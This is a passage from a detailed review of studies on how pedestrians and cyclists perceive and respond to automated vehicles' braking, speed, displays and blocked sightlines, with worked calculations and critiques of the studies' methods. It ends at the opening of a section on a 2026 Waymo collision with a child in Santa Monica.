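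The Braunschweig encounters offer some support for this. Zhang and colleagues used the same three names for yielding and not yielding, but defined them by position. In an "active yield" the driver was ahead of the cyclist and gave way, and in a "passive yield" the driver was level with the cyclist or behind. Drivers who took the cyclist's priority left slightly more time between the two vehicles than drivers who yielded. The median post-encroachment time, which shows how narrowly two road users missed each other, was 1.48 seconds when the driver went first, 1.20 seconds for active yield and 1.26 seconds for passive yield.

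This is weak evidence that cutting across is safe. The differences are under 0.3 seconds, and the team kept only encounters with a gap shorter than 2.5 seconds. Drivers probably went first mainly when they were well ahead. A yielding driver who sets off as soon as the cyclist has passed also produces a short gap without putting anyone in danger. Zhang and colleagues also measured how many seconds away the second road user was when the first reached the crossing point. This time was longest when a driver who was ahead gave way (2.77 seconds) and shortest when the driver went first (1.97 seconds).

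The Dresden comparison also sets a low standard, because it measures the accelerating car against late braking, which people had already rated below early braking. The difference in how safe the two felt was not significant, but with 42 participants, that doesn't show that they felt equally safe.

Developers therefore shouldn't treat this result as a reason to have cars turn in front of cyclists, because the safety margin depends on predicting the cyclist's speed correctly. Suppose a car detects a cyclist 20 m from the crossing point, assumes a speed of 18 km/h and plans to be clear 1.5 seconds before the cyclist arrives. If the cyclist is actually riding an electric bicycle at 25 km/h, they will arrive 1.1 seconds earlier than expected, which cuts the margin to 0.4 seconds. The same mistake would matter much less if the car were yielding, because it would already be stopping.

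### Pedestrians and turning cars

The companion video experiment, *What to rely on* (2023), tested how pedestrians respond to turning automated vehicles. The vehicle's movement and distance remained the main influences on whether people chose to cross and how safe they felt. Earlier studies had found the same for vehicles driving straight on, and concluded that an automated vehicle could reassure pedestrians simply by driving like a good human driver. The experiment suggests that this also holds when the vehicle is turning, which is a more ambiguous situation.

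Distance probably matters here for the same reason as in Leeds, where people who crossed early seemed to judge the gap and ignore the braking. A pedestrian who has time to cross before a turning car arrives doesn't need to know whether it will yield.

Both laboratory experiments used vehicle movements based on observations of human drivers. Harkin reports that early, continuous slowing went with more confident behaviour and higher perceived safety across all three studies, while abrupt movement made people more cautious. In the laboratory, the effect of automation was less consistent and depended on the situation.

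However, developers need a narrower definition of "good human driving" before they can copy it, because the car that braked late and the car that cut across also behaved as human drivers sometimes do. The experiments support copying drivers who begin slowing early and keep slowing.

### A seemingly driverless car in Munich

The third Dresden study, *Predictors of cyclists’ and pedestrians’ behavior in interactions with turning (Automated) vehicles* (2025), moved to real traffic at a junction with traffic lights in Munich. A hidden driver turned a seemingly driverless vehicle while cyclists and pedestrians who knew nothing about the study crossed in front of it. The researchers compared these encounters with others in which the driver was visible.

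Cameras recorded how people crossed, when they turned their heads towards the vehicle and how they reacted afterwards. Researchers then asked people about the encounter. The team included age, gender and the vehicle's movement in the analysis to check whether any of these explained an apparent effect of automation. Checking movement is particularly important in a hidden-driver study, because a person concealed in a seat may drive differently from one sitting normally.

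The vehicles' movement was especially important for how people behaved, and it also seemed to influence how safe they felt. This is valuable support for the laboratory results because these people were crossing a real street on their own errands. It is still weaker evidence than an experiment on braking would provide, because drivers brake in response to the people ahead, so a pedestrian's hesitation can cause a different braking pattern as well as result from one.

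The traffic light may also have made people more confident. In the Michigan experiment, people trusted automated cars more at crossings with a light. Pedestrians and cyclists with a green light in Munich could rely on it as well as on the car's movement, so the results may not carry over to junctions without traffic lights.

### Why people looked longer at the driverless car

The apparent absence of a driver changed behaviour even after the team accounted for movement. According to Lee and Domeyer's summary, people started crossing sooner in front of the seemingly driverless car and turned their heads towards it more often, while crossing and afterwards. They did not report feeling less safe.

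Harkin interprets the extra looking as greater vigilance. That is a natural reading, because a person who can't make eye contact with a driver may keep checking the car. In Michigan, too, people who trusted automated cars less tended to look at them more while crossing.

Curiosity explains some of the other observations better. Looking back after crossing does little to protect people, because they have already left the car's path. Younger people and men looked back more often, which Lee and Domeyer suggest could reflect an interest in technology, though it could also reflect a different sense of risk. People who were mainly worried would also tend to set off later, but the people observed set off sooner. Probably some people were checking an unfamiliar car for danger and others looked because it was unusual.

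The size of the effect is hard to interpret because only 18.7% of people recognised the vehicle as automated. If only those people reacted, the effect on them must have been more than five times the average across everyone. Others may have noticed something odd, such as an empty-looking seat, without concluding that the car drove itself.

What people know beforehand also seems to matter. Citing a simulator study of drivers overtaking, Lee and Domeyer note that experiments tend to find that people treat automated vehicles differently when participants are told about the vehicles in advance, but often find no difference when they aren't told. In that study, drivers behaved the same towards vehicles labelled automated and human-driven when both moved identically.

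In daily traffic, then, how an automated car brakes probably affects people more than whether its driver's seat is empty. The empty seat may matter more where people easily recognise the cars and have strong opinions about them, but it is unclear whether they would feel more or less safe, since older pedestrians in Munich reported feeling safer with the seemingly driverless vehicle.

### What is different on a bicycle

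A cyclist approaching a junction has to decide whether to ride on or brake while the car is still moving, whereas a pedestrian at the kerb can wait until the car has stopped and lose only a few seconds.

Suppose a cyclist takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². At 18 km/h, they need about 9 m to stop, so they must decide whether to brake at least 1.8 seconds before they would reach the car's path. At 25 km/h, they need 15 m and must decide at least 2.2 seconds before. The yielding and turning cars in the first table began to differ only 2.4 seconds before the yielding car stopped. If the cyclist would reach the car's path just as the yielding car stops, they have about half a second to notice the difference at 18 km/h and about 0.2 seconds at 25 km/h. Gentle braking takes longer than that to notice, so a careful cyclist will often brake for a car that was going to yield.

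Braking and speeding up again takes more effort for a cyclist than pausing does for a pedestrian. A rider and bicycle weighing 90 kg carry about 1,100 joules of energy at 18 km/h. A rider pedalling at 100 watts needs 11 seconds to replace that after a full stop, even without air resistance. At very low speed, the rider must also work to stay balanced or put a foot down. Cyclists therefore have good reasons to keep rolling, which makes early information more useful to them than to pedestrians.

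A cyclist who slows down to see what a car does can also create a new misunderstanding. Lee and Domeyer describe research at a Swedish junction without traffic lights, which found that drivers relied on the cyclist's movement, but that glances and pedalling also affected whether they yielded. A cyclist who stops pedalling to watch a car may therefore look as if they are giving way. If an automated car also classifies this as giving way, it may stop yielding just as the cyclist becomes convinced that it will yield.

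The direction the car comes from also matters. The Dresden cyclists faced an oncoming car and could watch it brake. In another common conflict, a car approaches from behind or alongside and turns right across a cycle lane. Its early braking can reassure riders only if they look over a shoulder or to the side and see it.

### Do cyclists trust automated vehicles less?

The 2026 virtual reality experiment by Colley and colleagues included this kind of right turn. Each participant played cyclist, pedestrian and driver, so differences between individuals don't affect the comparison. As cyclists, they rode straight on while the automated vehicles waited to turn right across their path.

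| Role | Trust (1 to 5) | Perceived safety (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 3.21 | 0.87 |
| Driver | 3.29 | 1.28 |
| Pedestrian | 3.53 | 1.23 |

Cyclists gave the lowest ratings for both trust and safety. Their safety ratings were significantly lower than those of both other groups, but their trust ratings differed significantly only from those of pedestrians. They also found the encounter more mentally demanding than pedestrians did and the vehicles harder to understand.

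Colley and colleagues attribute the lower trust to cyclists' higher speed and longer braking distance, which leave less time to judge whether a car will yield. They also acknowledge that the simulated bicycle's brakes responded slowly, which could itself make riders feel unsafe, and that the scenarios differed between roles.

Cyclists and pedestrians faced different scenarios, which seriously weakens the comparison. The vehicle turned across the cyclist's path but drove straight towards the pedestrian's crossing before stopping. The cyclists' lower trust could therefore come from being on a bicycle or from facing a turning car. To separate these causes, an experiment would need to have both groups encounter the same turning vehicle.

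The eye-tracking data show that cyclists may notice a car late. In scenes where other people crossed the rider's path and the vehicles had no light, cyclists took about 7 seconds to first look at an automated vehicle, according to the team's statistical model. Pedestrians took less than 1 second. A light band on all sides of the vehicle brought the cyclists' first look forward by about 3.4 seconds in those scenes but made almost no difference in the others. A display visible from the side may therefore help cyclists, but not pedestrians, notice the car.

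Cyclists took slightly longer to enter the junction with the light (20.2 seconds) than without it (18.8 seconds), possibly because of its timing. Participants had read in their instructions that the light would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross, but it blinked only once the vehicle had fully stopped. Riders who waited for the blink would have ignored earlier slowing that they could have acted on. Colley and colleagues recommend that future displays signal 3 to 5 seconds before the vehicle would arrive.

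In general, displays may also help cyclists less than they help pedestrians. Lee and Domeyer report an online questionnaire in which people in the UK and Australia responded to images of shared spaces. Displays made pedestrians feel more secure, more relaxed and more willing to cross. They made cyclists feel more secure, but no more relaxed or willing to cross.

### The Delft survey: when slowing is unclear

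In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *A social driving style of highly automated vehicles from cyclists' perspective*, Dimitroulis (2024) asked 76 people living in the Netherlands to imagine cycling past automated cars in The Hague. They read seven descriptions, five of which involved a junction. They rated their trust and sense of safety from 1 to 5 and chose how they would react.

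| What the automated car does | Trust | Perceived safety | Would keep cycling at the same speed | Would brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows clearly and indicates that the cyclist can go first | 3.14 | 3.18 | 39% | 32% |
| Slows smoothly without a clear intention | 2.36 | 2.42 | 18% | 62% |
| Comes from the opposite direction, slows and turns left | 2.89 | 2.92 | 46% | 29% |
| Shows on a display that it will wait | 3.66 | 3.59 | 61% | 11% |
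| Shows on a display that it will not wait | 3.03 | 2.64 | 11% | 84% |

The car that slowed smoothly without making clear what it would do got the lowest trust and safety ratings in the survey. It scored below a car that suddenly accelerated alongside the cyclist on a straight road, and below one that announced it would not give way. People seem to have disliked not knowing what the car would do more than being refused priority. This could also explain why the Dresden participants tolerated the car that cut across.

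The survey can't show that smooth slowing caused the low rating, although the result seems to contradict the case for gentle, early slowing. The two slowing cars in the first rows of the table differed both in how they slowed and in how clear their intention was. Respondents also read that the intention was unclear instead of having to interpret the car's movement, so a low rating was almost the only sensible answer. In the Dresden videos, people could watch early braking continue, and that made them more willing to ride on.

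The thesis is also inconsistent about the clearly slowing car. In the questionnaire, the car lets the cyclist go first, but in the results chapter, it signals that it will pass in front. Respondents saw the questionnaire, so the scores in the table most likely refer to a yielding car. The oncoming car that turned left is also a poor match for the Dresden experiment, because the imagined cyclist was turning right and would end up riding alongside it.

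What respondents said they would do is more useful than the small differences between scores. Even when the car slowed clearly and was going to yield, nearly a third would have braked. Others chose to slow down first, and one wrote of the unclear car, "I decrease the speed to make sure that the car stops for me". So when an automated car waits for a cyclist to go first, the cyclist may still be waiting for proof that it has stopped.

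Good braking may not win over every cyclist either. In his Dresden thesis, *Acceptance of Vulnerable Road Users towards Automated Vehicles in Urban Traffic*, Kevin Harkin used focus groups and surveys and found that attitudes to automated vehicles depended mainly on whether people expected encounters to be safe, reliable and easy to interpret. That supports making braking understandable. But cyclists' intentions to sabotage the vehicles had more to do with concerns about the environment, data privacy and the general climate on the roads.

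### How thin the evidence on cyclists is

The Dresden video experiment appears to be the only one of these studies that directly compared early and late braking for cyclists. Its 42 participants could not fall or crash, and they only said what they would do and didn't have to steer or brake in front of a moving car. The Munich study observed real cyclists, but it combined them with pedestrians and did not assign braking styles at random. Colley and colleagues had people pedal, but every vehicle yielded and the team didn't vary the braking. Their participants were aged 21 to 30, and the team didn't ask for cycling experience. Dimitroulis recruited mainly through personal contacts and student networks in a country where cycling is unusually common.

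The wider field also has fewer studies of cyclists than of pedestrians. Of the 15 articles in the journal issue that Lee and Domeyer introduced in 2025, six were about pedestrians encountering automated vehicles and three were about cyclists encountering them. Two of those three, including the Munich study, also covered pedestrians. The third used a hidden driver and eye tracking at a Dutch junction without traffic lights to test whether cyclists noticed that no driver was visible.

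At Alcalá, pedestrians walked in front of a real car that a computer stopped in exactly repeatable ways. No study here had cyclists ride towards such a car. A test like that could keep the riders a safe distance from the car and record when they stopped pedalling, when they braked and how fast they were going. The car would need to turn and sometimes go first, because riders who know that it always yields have no reason to watch how it slows.

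## Slow automated shuttles: is low speed enough?

Many automated shuttles drive slowly all the time instead of slowing down for each person they meet. For example, a minibus that began scheduled service in Saxony in July 2025 had a top speed of 18 km/h during its test phase (Fraunhofer IWU, 2025). People can't tell from a constant speed whether a vehicle will stop, so even one this slow may need to brake early.

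### The WEpods: safer nearby, less safe at junctions

The WEpods were small automated buses that ran among ordinary traffic in the Dutch province of Gelderland, including on the campus of Wageningen University. Their top speed was 15 km/h, and each carried a steward. *Safety of Pedestrians and Cyclists when Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (Rodríguez Cabezas, 2017), a master's thesis at Delft, surveyed 198 people at Wageningen University and analysed 196 responses. Most respondents were students, and the average age was 26.

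Everyone answered both as a pedestrian and as a cyclist. They rated how safe they felt from 1 to 5, first around ordinary motor vehicles travelling at up to 30 km/h and then around the WEpods. During the first set of questions, they did not know that the survey was about automated vehicles.

| Situation | Ordinary vehicles, up to 30 km/h | WEpods, up to 15 km/h | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing the road, as a pedestrian | 3.21 | 3.73 | < 0.001 |
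| Sharing the road, as a cyclist | 3.61 | 3.78 | 0.046 |
| At junctions without signals, as a cyclist | 3.82 | 3.60 | 0.005 |

As pedestrians, people felt about equally safe with WEpods and ordinary vehicles at junctions (p = 0.246). When asked how they would cross, 37 people chose a more cautious option for the WEpods than for ordinary vehicles, such as walking to a marked crossing, while 17 chose a less cautious one and 140 chose the same option for both (p = 0.028). As cyclists, they showed no significant difference in how they would cross.

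The p-values for these six comparisons are not corrected for multiple testing. With the correction that the Alcalá team used, only results with p-values below about 0.008 would be significant. Two results meet that threshold. Pedestrians felt safer sharing the road with the WEpods, and cyclists felt less safe with them at junctions. The other two results, which are significant only without the correction, may be due to chance.

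Rodríguez Cabezas interprets the preference for marked crossings as a sign that pedestrians felt less safe. It could also mean that they weren't sure who had priority. In interviews before the survey, 5 of 17 people wrongly thought that the WEpods had priority over pedestrians and cyclists at the campus junctions. People who believe this have a reason to use a zebra crossing even if the shuttle seems safe to them.

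### Speed or automation?

The survey compared automated vehicles at 15 km/h with human-driven ones at 30 km/h, so it can't separate the effect of lower speed from the effect of removing the driver. The combined effect on the rating was 0.52 points for pedestrians sharing the road. Lower speed could account for all of it, or it could, for example, have added 0.8 points while removing the driver subtracted 0.28. To separate the two effects, the survey would also have needed questions about human-driven vehicles at 15 km/h or automated ones at 30 km/h.

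Rodríguez Cabezas argues that speed can't be the only factor, because if it were, low speed should have made people feel safer at junctions too. I think this argument holds if low speed never makes anyone feel less safe.

 Something else about the WEpods must then have lowered cyclists' ratings at junctions by at least 0.22 points.

People may be reacting to something other than the shuttle's automation. The shape of the WEpods made it hard to tell which way they were going to drive. Of 22 people interviewed, 10 found the direction unclear and 8 could tell only when the shuttle was moving. This matters much more when a shuttle is standing at a junction than when it is driving along a straight road.

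Low speed may also be a drawback at junctions. If a vehicle has to travel 10 m to clear a junction, a car at 30 km/h takes 1.2 seconds and a shuttle at 15 km/h takes 2.4 seconds. A cyclist riding at 18 km/h may have to brake for the shuttle when a car would already have gone.

Most respondents were also imagining the encounter, since only 39 had interacted with a WEpod. Those 39 felt safer sharing the road with the shuttles than the others did, both as pedestrians (4.11 compared with 3.63) and as cyclists (4.08 compared with 3.69), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how safe they felt at junctions. Experience may therefore make people less uneasy about slow shuttles in general while leaving them unsure who goes first. However, people who were already comfortable with the shuttles may have been more likely to approach them.

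About 81% of respondents trusted a WEpod to stop in every possible situation, even when other people broke the traffic rules. They were less concerned about the shuttles than the 35 respondents who doubted this, but they did not feel significantly safer at junctions. With so few doubters, the survey could have missed a modest difference.

### What Londoners said and what they did

In 2018, four driverless pods carried passengers along a path in Greenwich shared with pedestrians and cyclists. The pods travelled at about 15 km/h, the same as the WEpods' top speed, and each had a steward on board. *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (Hulse, 2023) combined a survey with observation of people who encountered the pods.

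In a survey before the trial, 267 people who lived or worked in the borough rated the risk of becoming a road casualty. They thought pedestrians would face about the same risk around automated vehicles as around human-driven ones (p = 0.541). The survey had no questions about how they would cross, so the ratings don't show what they planned to do.

Observers then recorded 330 encounters between pods and people, 66 with people crossing the path and 264 with people travelling along it. They counted only encounters that began with a pod moving at constant speed, so people could not use early slowing as a cue.

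| What people did when crossing | Share of the 66 | Stepped out with the pod 10 m away or less |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed in front of the pod | 48% | 53% |
| Stepped out, then went behind the pod | 41% | 96% |
| Waited for the pod to pass | 11% | Not applicable |

Almost nine in ten people therefore didn't wait, compared with 60 to 65% at similar unmarked crossing points in the earlier studies of human-driven vehicles that Hulse cites. The Londoners weren't necessarily bolder, because many of them walked round the back of the pod. Only about a quarter of the 66 crossed in front of a pod that was 10 m away or less.

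Hulse classes a gap of 10 m or less as unsafe. An average adult needs about 2.6 seconds to cross the pods' lane, and in that time a pod travels 10.8 m. The calculation assumes that the pod doesn't brake, which makes it a poor guide to the danger from a vehicle that has detected the person. If a vehicle travelling at speed v is T seconds away, the distance is vT, and the deceleration rate it needs to stop in that distance is

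a = v²/(2vT) = v/(2T)

For the same gap in seconds, the braking a vehicle needs is proportional to its speed. A pod 10 m, or 2.4 seconds, away needs only 0.9 m/s², about as little as the Alcalá car in its gentle runs. A car at 50 km/h with the same gap in seconds needs 2.9 m/s². Stepping out in front of a slow pod can therefore be much safer than the gap alone suggests, as long as the pod detects the person promptly.

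The observers couldn't systematically record how the pods behaved, so it is unclear how often pods braked for people who stepped out. They saw no collisions.

People who met the pods while walking, jogging or cycling along the path were far less bold. Of these, 95% moved aside when a pod came towards them, and 73% did when it came from behind. Without pods on the path, 54% of people had kept to the middle or spread out across it. Hulse suggests that people were uncertain and uncomfortable around the pods, and warns that moving aside repeatedly could become inconvenient on a path with many pods.

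Stepping aside also takes almost no time, whereas waiting to cross takes several seconds, so the difference between the two situations may not reflect a difference in fear. People also had good reason to move, since they had no sign that the pod would make room for them.

The survey and the crossing behaviour may not conflict, even though respondents saw no safety benefit in automated vehicles and people on the path were bold in front of them. The two groups were different people, and respondents were asked about automated vehicles in traffic generally, while those on the path met small pods travelling at 15 km/h. Most likely, people on the path were responding to the pods' low speed, regardless of their views on automation. Confirming this would require a comparison with a human-driven vehicle on the same path at the same speed, which the study didn't include.

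### Chemnitz: separating speed from automation

Researchers from Chemnitz University of Technology and TU Berlin ran two trials with an automated shuttle on a Chemnitz campus in July and August 2026. They announced preliminary results that October in *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026), a press release distributed by the German science news service idw. The release gives no sample sizes, speeds or scores, so the size of the effects will remain unclear until the teams publish a full paper.

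In one trial, the shuttle approached pedestrians at different speeds while simulating automated, manual and remote driving. Overall, participants rated the encounter as safe, comfortable and efficient. Higher speed slightly lowered perceived safety and comfort but raised perceived efficiency, perhaps because people waited less. A shuttle 20 m away takes 7.2 seconds to arrive at 10 km/h and 4.8 seconds at 15 km/h.

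The operating mode made no significant difference, though the trial may have missed a small effect. Because the trial varied speed and mode separately, its results can distinguish their effects, which the WEpods survey could not do. They suggest that pedestrians felt safer around the WEpods because the shuttles were slow, and that the absence of a driver mattered little. The trial included only pedestrians, so it doesn't explain why cyclists felt less safe with the WEpods at junctions.

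The other trial varied how the shuttle braked and how far away it stopped. Both substantially affected how pedestrians perceived the encounter. The stopping-distance result, which came from a real vehicle, agrees with the Lyon ratings from virtual reality. The release does not identify the preferred braking profile, so the trial isn't yet evidence for early braking. But if the approach speeds were typical of shuttles, the trial suggests that how a shuttle stops matters even at low speed.

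### What low speed buys and what it leaves to braking

Low speed makes late braking gentler but no earlier. A vehicle that brakes evenly from speed v over a distance d takes 2d/v seconds to stop, so people have that long to notice that it is slowing. The next table compares the Alcalá car with a shuttle travelling at 15 km/h.

| Vehicle | Distance from braking onset to stop | Deceleration rate | Time from onset to stop |
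|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 30 km/h | 40 m | 0.9 m/s² | 9.6 s |
| Car at 30 km/h | 20 m | 1.7 m/s² | 4.8 s |
| Shuttle at 15 km/h | 10 m | 0.9 m/s² | 4.8 s |
| Shuttle at 15 km/h | 5 m | 1.7 m/s² | 2.4 s |
| Shuttle at 15 km/h | 3 m | 2.9 m/s² | 1.4 s |

A shuttle that starts braking 10 m before its stopping point slows as gently as the car that braked from 40 m, but gives people only half as much notice. If it waits until 3 m, it brakes almost hard enough to count as severe evasive action, despite its low speed. People who can't tell whether a shuttle will stop therefore still need it to start slowing early. They may even be more likely to misread a shuttle than a faster vehicle, since people tend to mistake low speed itself for yielding.

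In the table, the car braking from 20 m and the shuttle braking from 10 m give the same notice but brake with different force. Comparing them in an experiment would help distinguish the effects of early braking from those of gentle braking, although researchers would need to check the effect of the different approach speeds separately.

Driving slowly everywhere also adds far more time to a trip than braking early. The London pods' 3.4 km route takes 13.6 minutes at 15 km/h and 6.8 minutes at 30 km/h, not counting stops. A car travelling at 30 km/h loses 2.4 seconds each time it starts braking at 40 m instead of 20 m. It would have to yield 170 times on that route to lose as much time as it would by driving at 15 km/h.

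That comparison favours early braking only for people the vehicle can detect in time. If someone appears 5 m ahead, a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h would have to brake at 6.9 m/s² to stop before reaching them, even if it reacted instantly. At 15 km/h, 1.7 m/s² would be enough.

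## Blocked views: where perceived safety and measured safety diverge

In most of the encounters so far, the person and the vehicle could see each other. On a busy street something often blocks the view, and then how safe people feel can be a poor guide to how safe they are. A vehicle that yields can hide a car in the next lane, so the person crossing may feel safe and walk into that car's path. If a parked van hides a person from an approaching vehicle, the vehicle can protect them by slowing as a precaution, but they won't feel safer because they don't know it slowed.

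### When the yielding vehicle hides the next lane

Suppose a lorry yields to a pedestrian on a street with two lanes running in the same direction. Each lane is 3.5 m wide, and the lorry is 2.5 m wide and centred in the near lane. The pedestrian has walked 2 m out from the kerb. The lorry's outer front corner limits their view of the far lane. By similar triangles, they can see 3.25 m along the middle of that lane for every metre between them and the lorry.

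| Distance to the lorry | Length of far lane in view | Time for a car at 50 km/h to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 6.5 m | 0.5 s |
| 5 m | 16 m | 1.2 s |
| 20 m | 65 m | 4.7 s |

A person walking at 1.4 m/s needs another 3.6 seconds to reach the far side. If the lorry has stopped 2 m or even 5 m away, they can't know that the far lane will stay clear that long unless they walk to the lorry's outer edge, stop and look. If the lorry is still 20 m away, they can see far enough.

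Early slowing could therefore help on a multi-lane road. In Leeds, when the car braked early, more people set off before it had stopped. On a wider road, this would put them in front of the lorry before it blocks much of their view. But it could also do harm if people who feel sure about the near lane stop checking the far one.

### The truck experiment

In August 2026, Ye and colleagues published a virtual reality experiment on this kind of crossing. They recruited 54 people aged 20 to 29 on the campus of Tongji University in Shanghai. Participants wore a headset and used a handheld controller to cross a one-way, two-lane road without traffic lights. In the near lane, two automated vehicles, either trucks or cars, stopped for them 5 m apart. In the far lane, an automated car either yielded or drove on. The weather was either dry or rainy. Everyone experienced all eight combinations in random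 order and rated the danger in each lane from 1 to 10 after every crossing.

The team measured safety in the far lane by the person's time advantage, which is how many seconds before the car they would reach the crossing point if both kept their speed. The table shows averages calculated from the results for the eight combinations.

| Vehicles in the near lane | Perceived risk, near lane | Perceived risk, far lane | Time advantage, far lane |
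|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 5.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 s |
| Trucks | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.4 s |

People clearly felt unsafe around the trucks, so the experiment is not a case of false reassurance, but they misjudged where the danger was. Replacing the cars with trucks raised perceived risk by 3 points in the near lane, where the trucks were stopping for them, and by only 1 point in the far lane, where they lost 1.5 seconds of their time advantage.

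The team's eye-tracking data from the trials with trucks in the rain fits this. Participants looked at the near-lane truck for 4.9 seconds on average and at the far-lane car for 0.6 seconds. Part of that difference arose because the truck was in view for much longer.

The experiment came closest to showing false reassurance when the car in the far lane yielded. The car signalled this on its roof and side, but it began to brake only within 10 m of the person, and its stopping distance under the team's settings was 11 m in the dry. When trucks blocked the view, people rated the far lane less risky if this car yielded than if it drove on (7.5 compared with 8.4), but their time advantage was no larger (0.3 seconds compared with 0.6). The time comparison is rough because the measure ignores braking and the values varied widely between people. Still, a car that signalled it was yielding but braked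 late seems to have made people feel safer without increasing their time advantage.

### How much of the danger came from the blocked view?

Participants entered the far lane about a second later when the near-lane vehicles were trucks, and by then the far-lane car was closer. Ye and colleagues calculate that this delay explains 27% of the loss in time advantage. They attribute the other 73% to the blocked view.

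This is plausible, but the 73% is what the delay doesn't explain, and the trucks differed from the cars in more than size. All the near-lane vehicles began braking 23 m away. The team gave the cars a stopping distance of 11 to 12 m and the trucks 18 m in the dry and 22 m in the rain. If the vehicles braked as specified, the cars stopped 11 to 12 m from the person, while the trucks stopped 5 m away in the dry and only 1 m in the rain. The lorry example shows how much the stopping position affects the view. The trucks' closer stops could also explain some of the fear in the near lane, since people in Lyon felt less safe when a car stopped closer to them.

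The simulated trucks were also 4 m wide, about 1.5 m wider than a normal truck, so they hid more than a real one would. To isolate the effect of the blocked view, researchers could repeat the experiment with a transparent truck of the same size that stops in the same place.

None of this tests early slowing directly. The braking onset in the near lane never changed, and all the vehicles braked hard, from 4.4 m/s² for a truck in the rain to 8.6 m/s² for a car in the dry.

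Ye and colleagues also report that, in dry weather, people kept a larger safety margin from the trucks than from the cars in the near lane. They interpret this as extra caution that partly made up for the danger. The result is doubtful because of how they measured the margin:

v/(a × (t₁ − t₀))

Here v is the vehicle's initial speed, a is its deceleration rate, t₁ is when the person leaves the lane, and t₀ is when the vehicle would have arrived without braking. The value is negative if the person leaves the lane before t₀, and the team treats lower values as safer. But the lowest negative values occur when the person leaves just before t₀. With a truck braking at 5.4 m/s², leaving 2 seconds before t₀ gives a value of about −1.3, while leaving 0.2 seconds before gives about −13.

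Values in the experiment averaged −0.18 but ranged from −13.7 to 0.14, so a few people who dashed in front of a truck could have produced the apparent gain in safety.

### Three warnings about the hidden car

The team also tried three warnings in the situation it considered most dangerous, with trucks in the near lane, rain and a far-lane car that didn't yield. One was a sign on the truck with the words "Caution blind spot". In another, the far-lane car projected the same words onto the road in front of it. The third was a three-second alarm in the headset.

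According to the published analysis, all three raised perceived risk in both lanes, by between 0.3 and 0.9 points. Only the projection also improved measured safety in the far lane, adding about 0.26 seconds to the time advantage. The sign on the truck made people wait 1.2 seconds longer and look at the truck for an extra 0.6 seconds, without measurably improving their safety. Ye and colleagues conclude that people need to know both that there is danger and where it is. This fits the result for the sign, which draws attention to the vehicle that has already stopped.

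However, the comparison seems to contain a mistake. The figures for the trials without a warning are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for trials in which the far-lane car yielded. In the trials with warnings, that car did not yield.

| Warning | Far-lane car | Perceived risk, far lane | Time advantage, far lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the team's comparison) | Listed as yielding | 7.70 | 0.18 s |
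| None | Listed as not yielding | 8.54 | 0.57 s |
| Alarm | Did not yield | 8.17 | 0.21 s |
| Sign on the truck | Did not yield | 8.00 | 0.17 s |
| Projection on the road | Did not yield | 8.57 | 0.44 s |

If the second row is the right comparison, no warning improved the time advantage, and two of the three coincided with lower perceived risk in the far lane. Only the rise in perceived risk in the near lane would remain. The paper may instead have swapped the labels of the two no-warning rows. That seems less likely, because people also rated the far lane as riskier when the car did not yield in the other three pairs of conditions. Until the team clarifies this, the projection's benefit is unproven.

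The projection also requires the hidden car to be automated and carry a projector, and a car that has recognised a blind spot well enough to warn people about it could slow down instead.

### Signals from another lane

Displays can also direct people's attention to the wrong lane. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (January 2026), 45 people aged 20 to 28 crossed a virtual four-lane, two-way street while the headset tracked their eyes. The vehicles had no display, one with instructions for the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"), or one that described the vehicle ("Braking" or "Driving").

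Displays that described the vehicle and displays that gave instructions both increased mental load and distraction. Descriptions were more distracting. With them, people looked longer at the display on the vehicle they were dealing with and also paid more attention to vehicles in the other lane. With instructions, people more often misjudged the situation when a vehicle in another lane was yielding but the one that mattered was not.

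This is probably because "Walk" sounds like permission to cross the whole street, while "Braking" clearly refers to one vehicle. Of the 45 participants, 35 were transport researchers or practitioners, so even people who know a lot about traffic can make this mistake.

People may make a similar mistake without a display. In the French simulator experiment *AUTOMA PIED*, participants accepted shorter gaps in mixed traffic, and these crossings often ended in a collision in the far lane. They may have treated one car's yielding as a sign that the street was safe.

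A vehicle's early slowing therefore gives pedestrians accurate information about only that vehicle's lane. That is all they need on a single-lane road, like those in Leeds and Lyon. On a wider road, early slowing can also make pedestrians feel safe crossing the other lanes when they aren't.

### Slowing for someone the car can't see

When a parked van hides the pedestrian, the vehicle can only pass slowly enough to stop if someone appears.

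Suppose a person steps out 12 m ahead. The vehicle takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If it is travelling at speed v, it needs this distance to stop:

d = 0.5v + v²/(2 × 7)

At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), an automated vehicle covers 5.6 m before it starts to brake, which leaves 6.4 m between it and the person. It needs 8.8 m to stop, so it hits the person at about 21 km/h. At 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), it covers 4.2 m before braking and 5 m while braking, so it stops after about 9 m, before reaching the person.

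| Speed when the person steps out | Distance covered before braking | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | Hits the person at 40 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 5.6 m | Hits the person at 21 km/h |
| 35 km/h | 4.9 m | Stops 0.4 m short |
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | Stops 2.9 m short |

Slowing from 40 to 35 km/h is enough to avoid the collision. From 40 km/h, the vehicle would have to brake at 9.6 m/s² to stop in time, but a real car can manage only roughly 9 m/s². A faster reaction would work, but the vehicle would have to respond within 0.29 seconds instead of 0.5.

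Driving past 30 m of parked cars at 30 km/h instead of 40 takes only 0.9 seconds longer. But if a person steps out just 5 m ahead, a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h can't stop in time and hits them at 27 km/h. It would have to be travelling at about 20 km/h to avoid hitting them.

Ratings are almost useless for judging this kind of slowing. Nobody can rate it unless someone steps out, and anyone who does sees a car brake very hard and stop less than 3 m away. That is much like the emergency stops that people in Lyon rated poorly, although older pedestrians gave them higher ratings. Pedestrians could therefore give a low perceived-safety score to the driving that protected them.

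People who can see the vehicle may also mistake its low speed for yielding, as in Leeds, and precautionary slowing could add to excessive trust.

### The collision near a school in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is the preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

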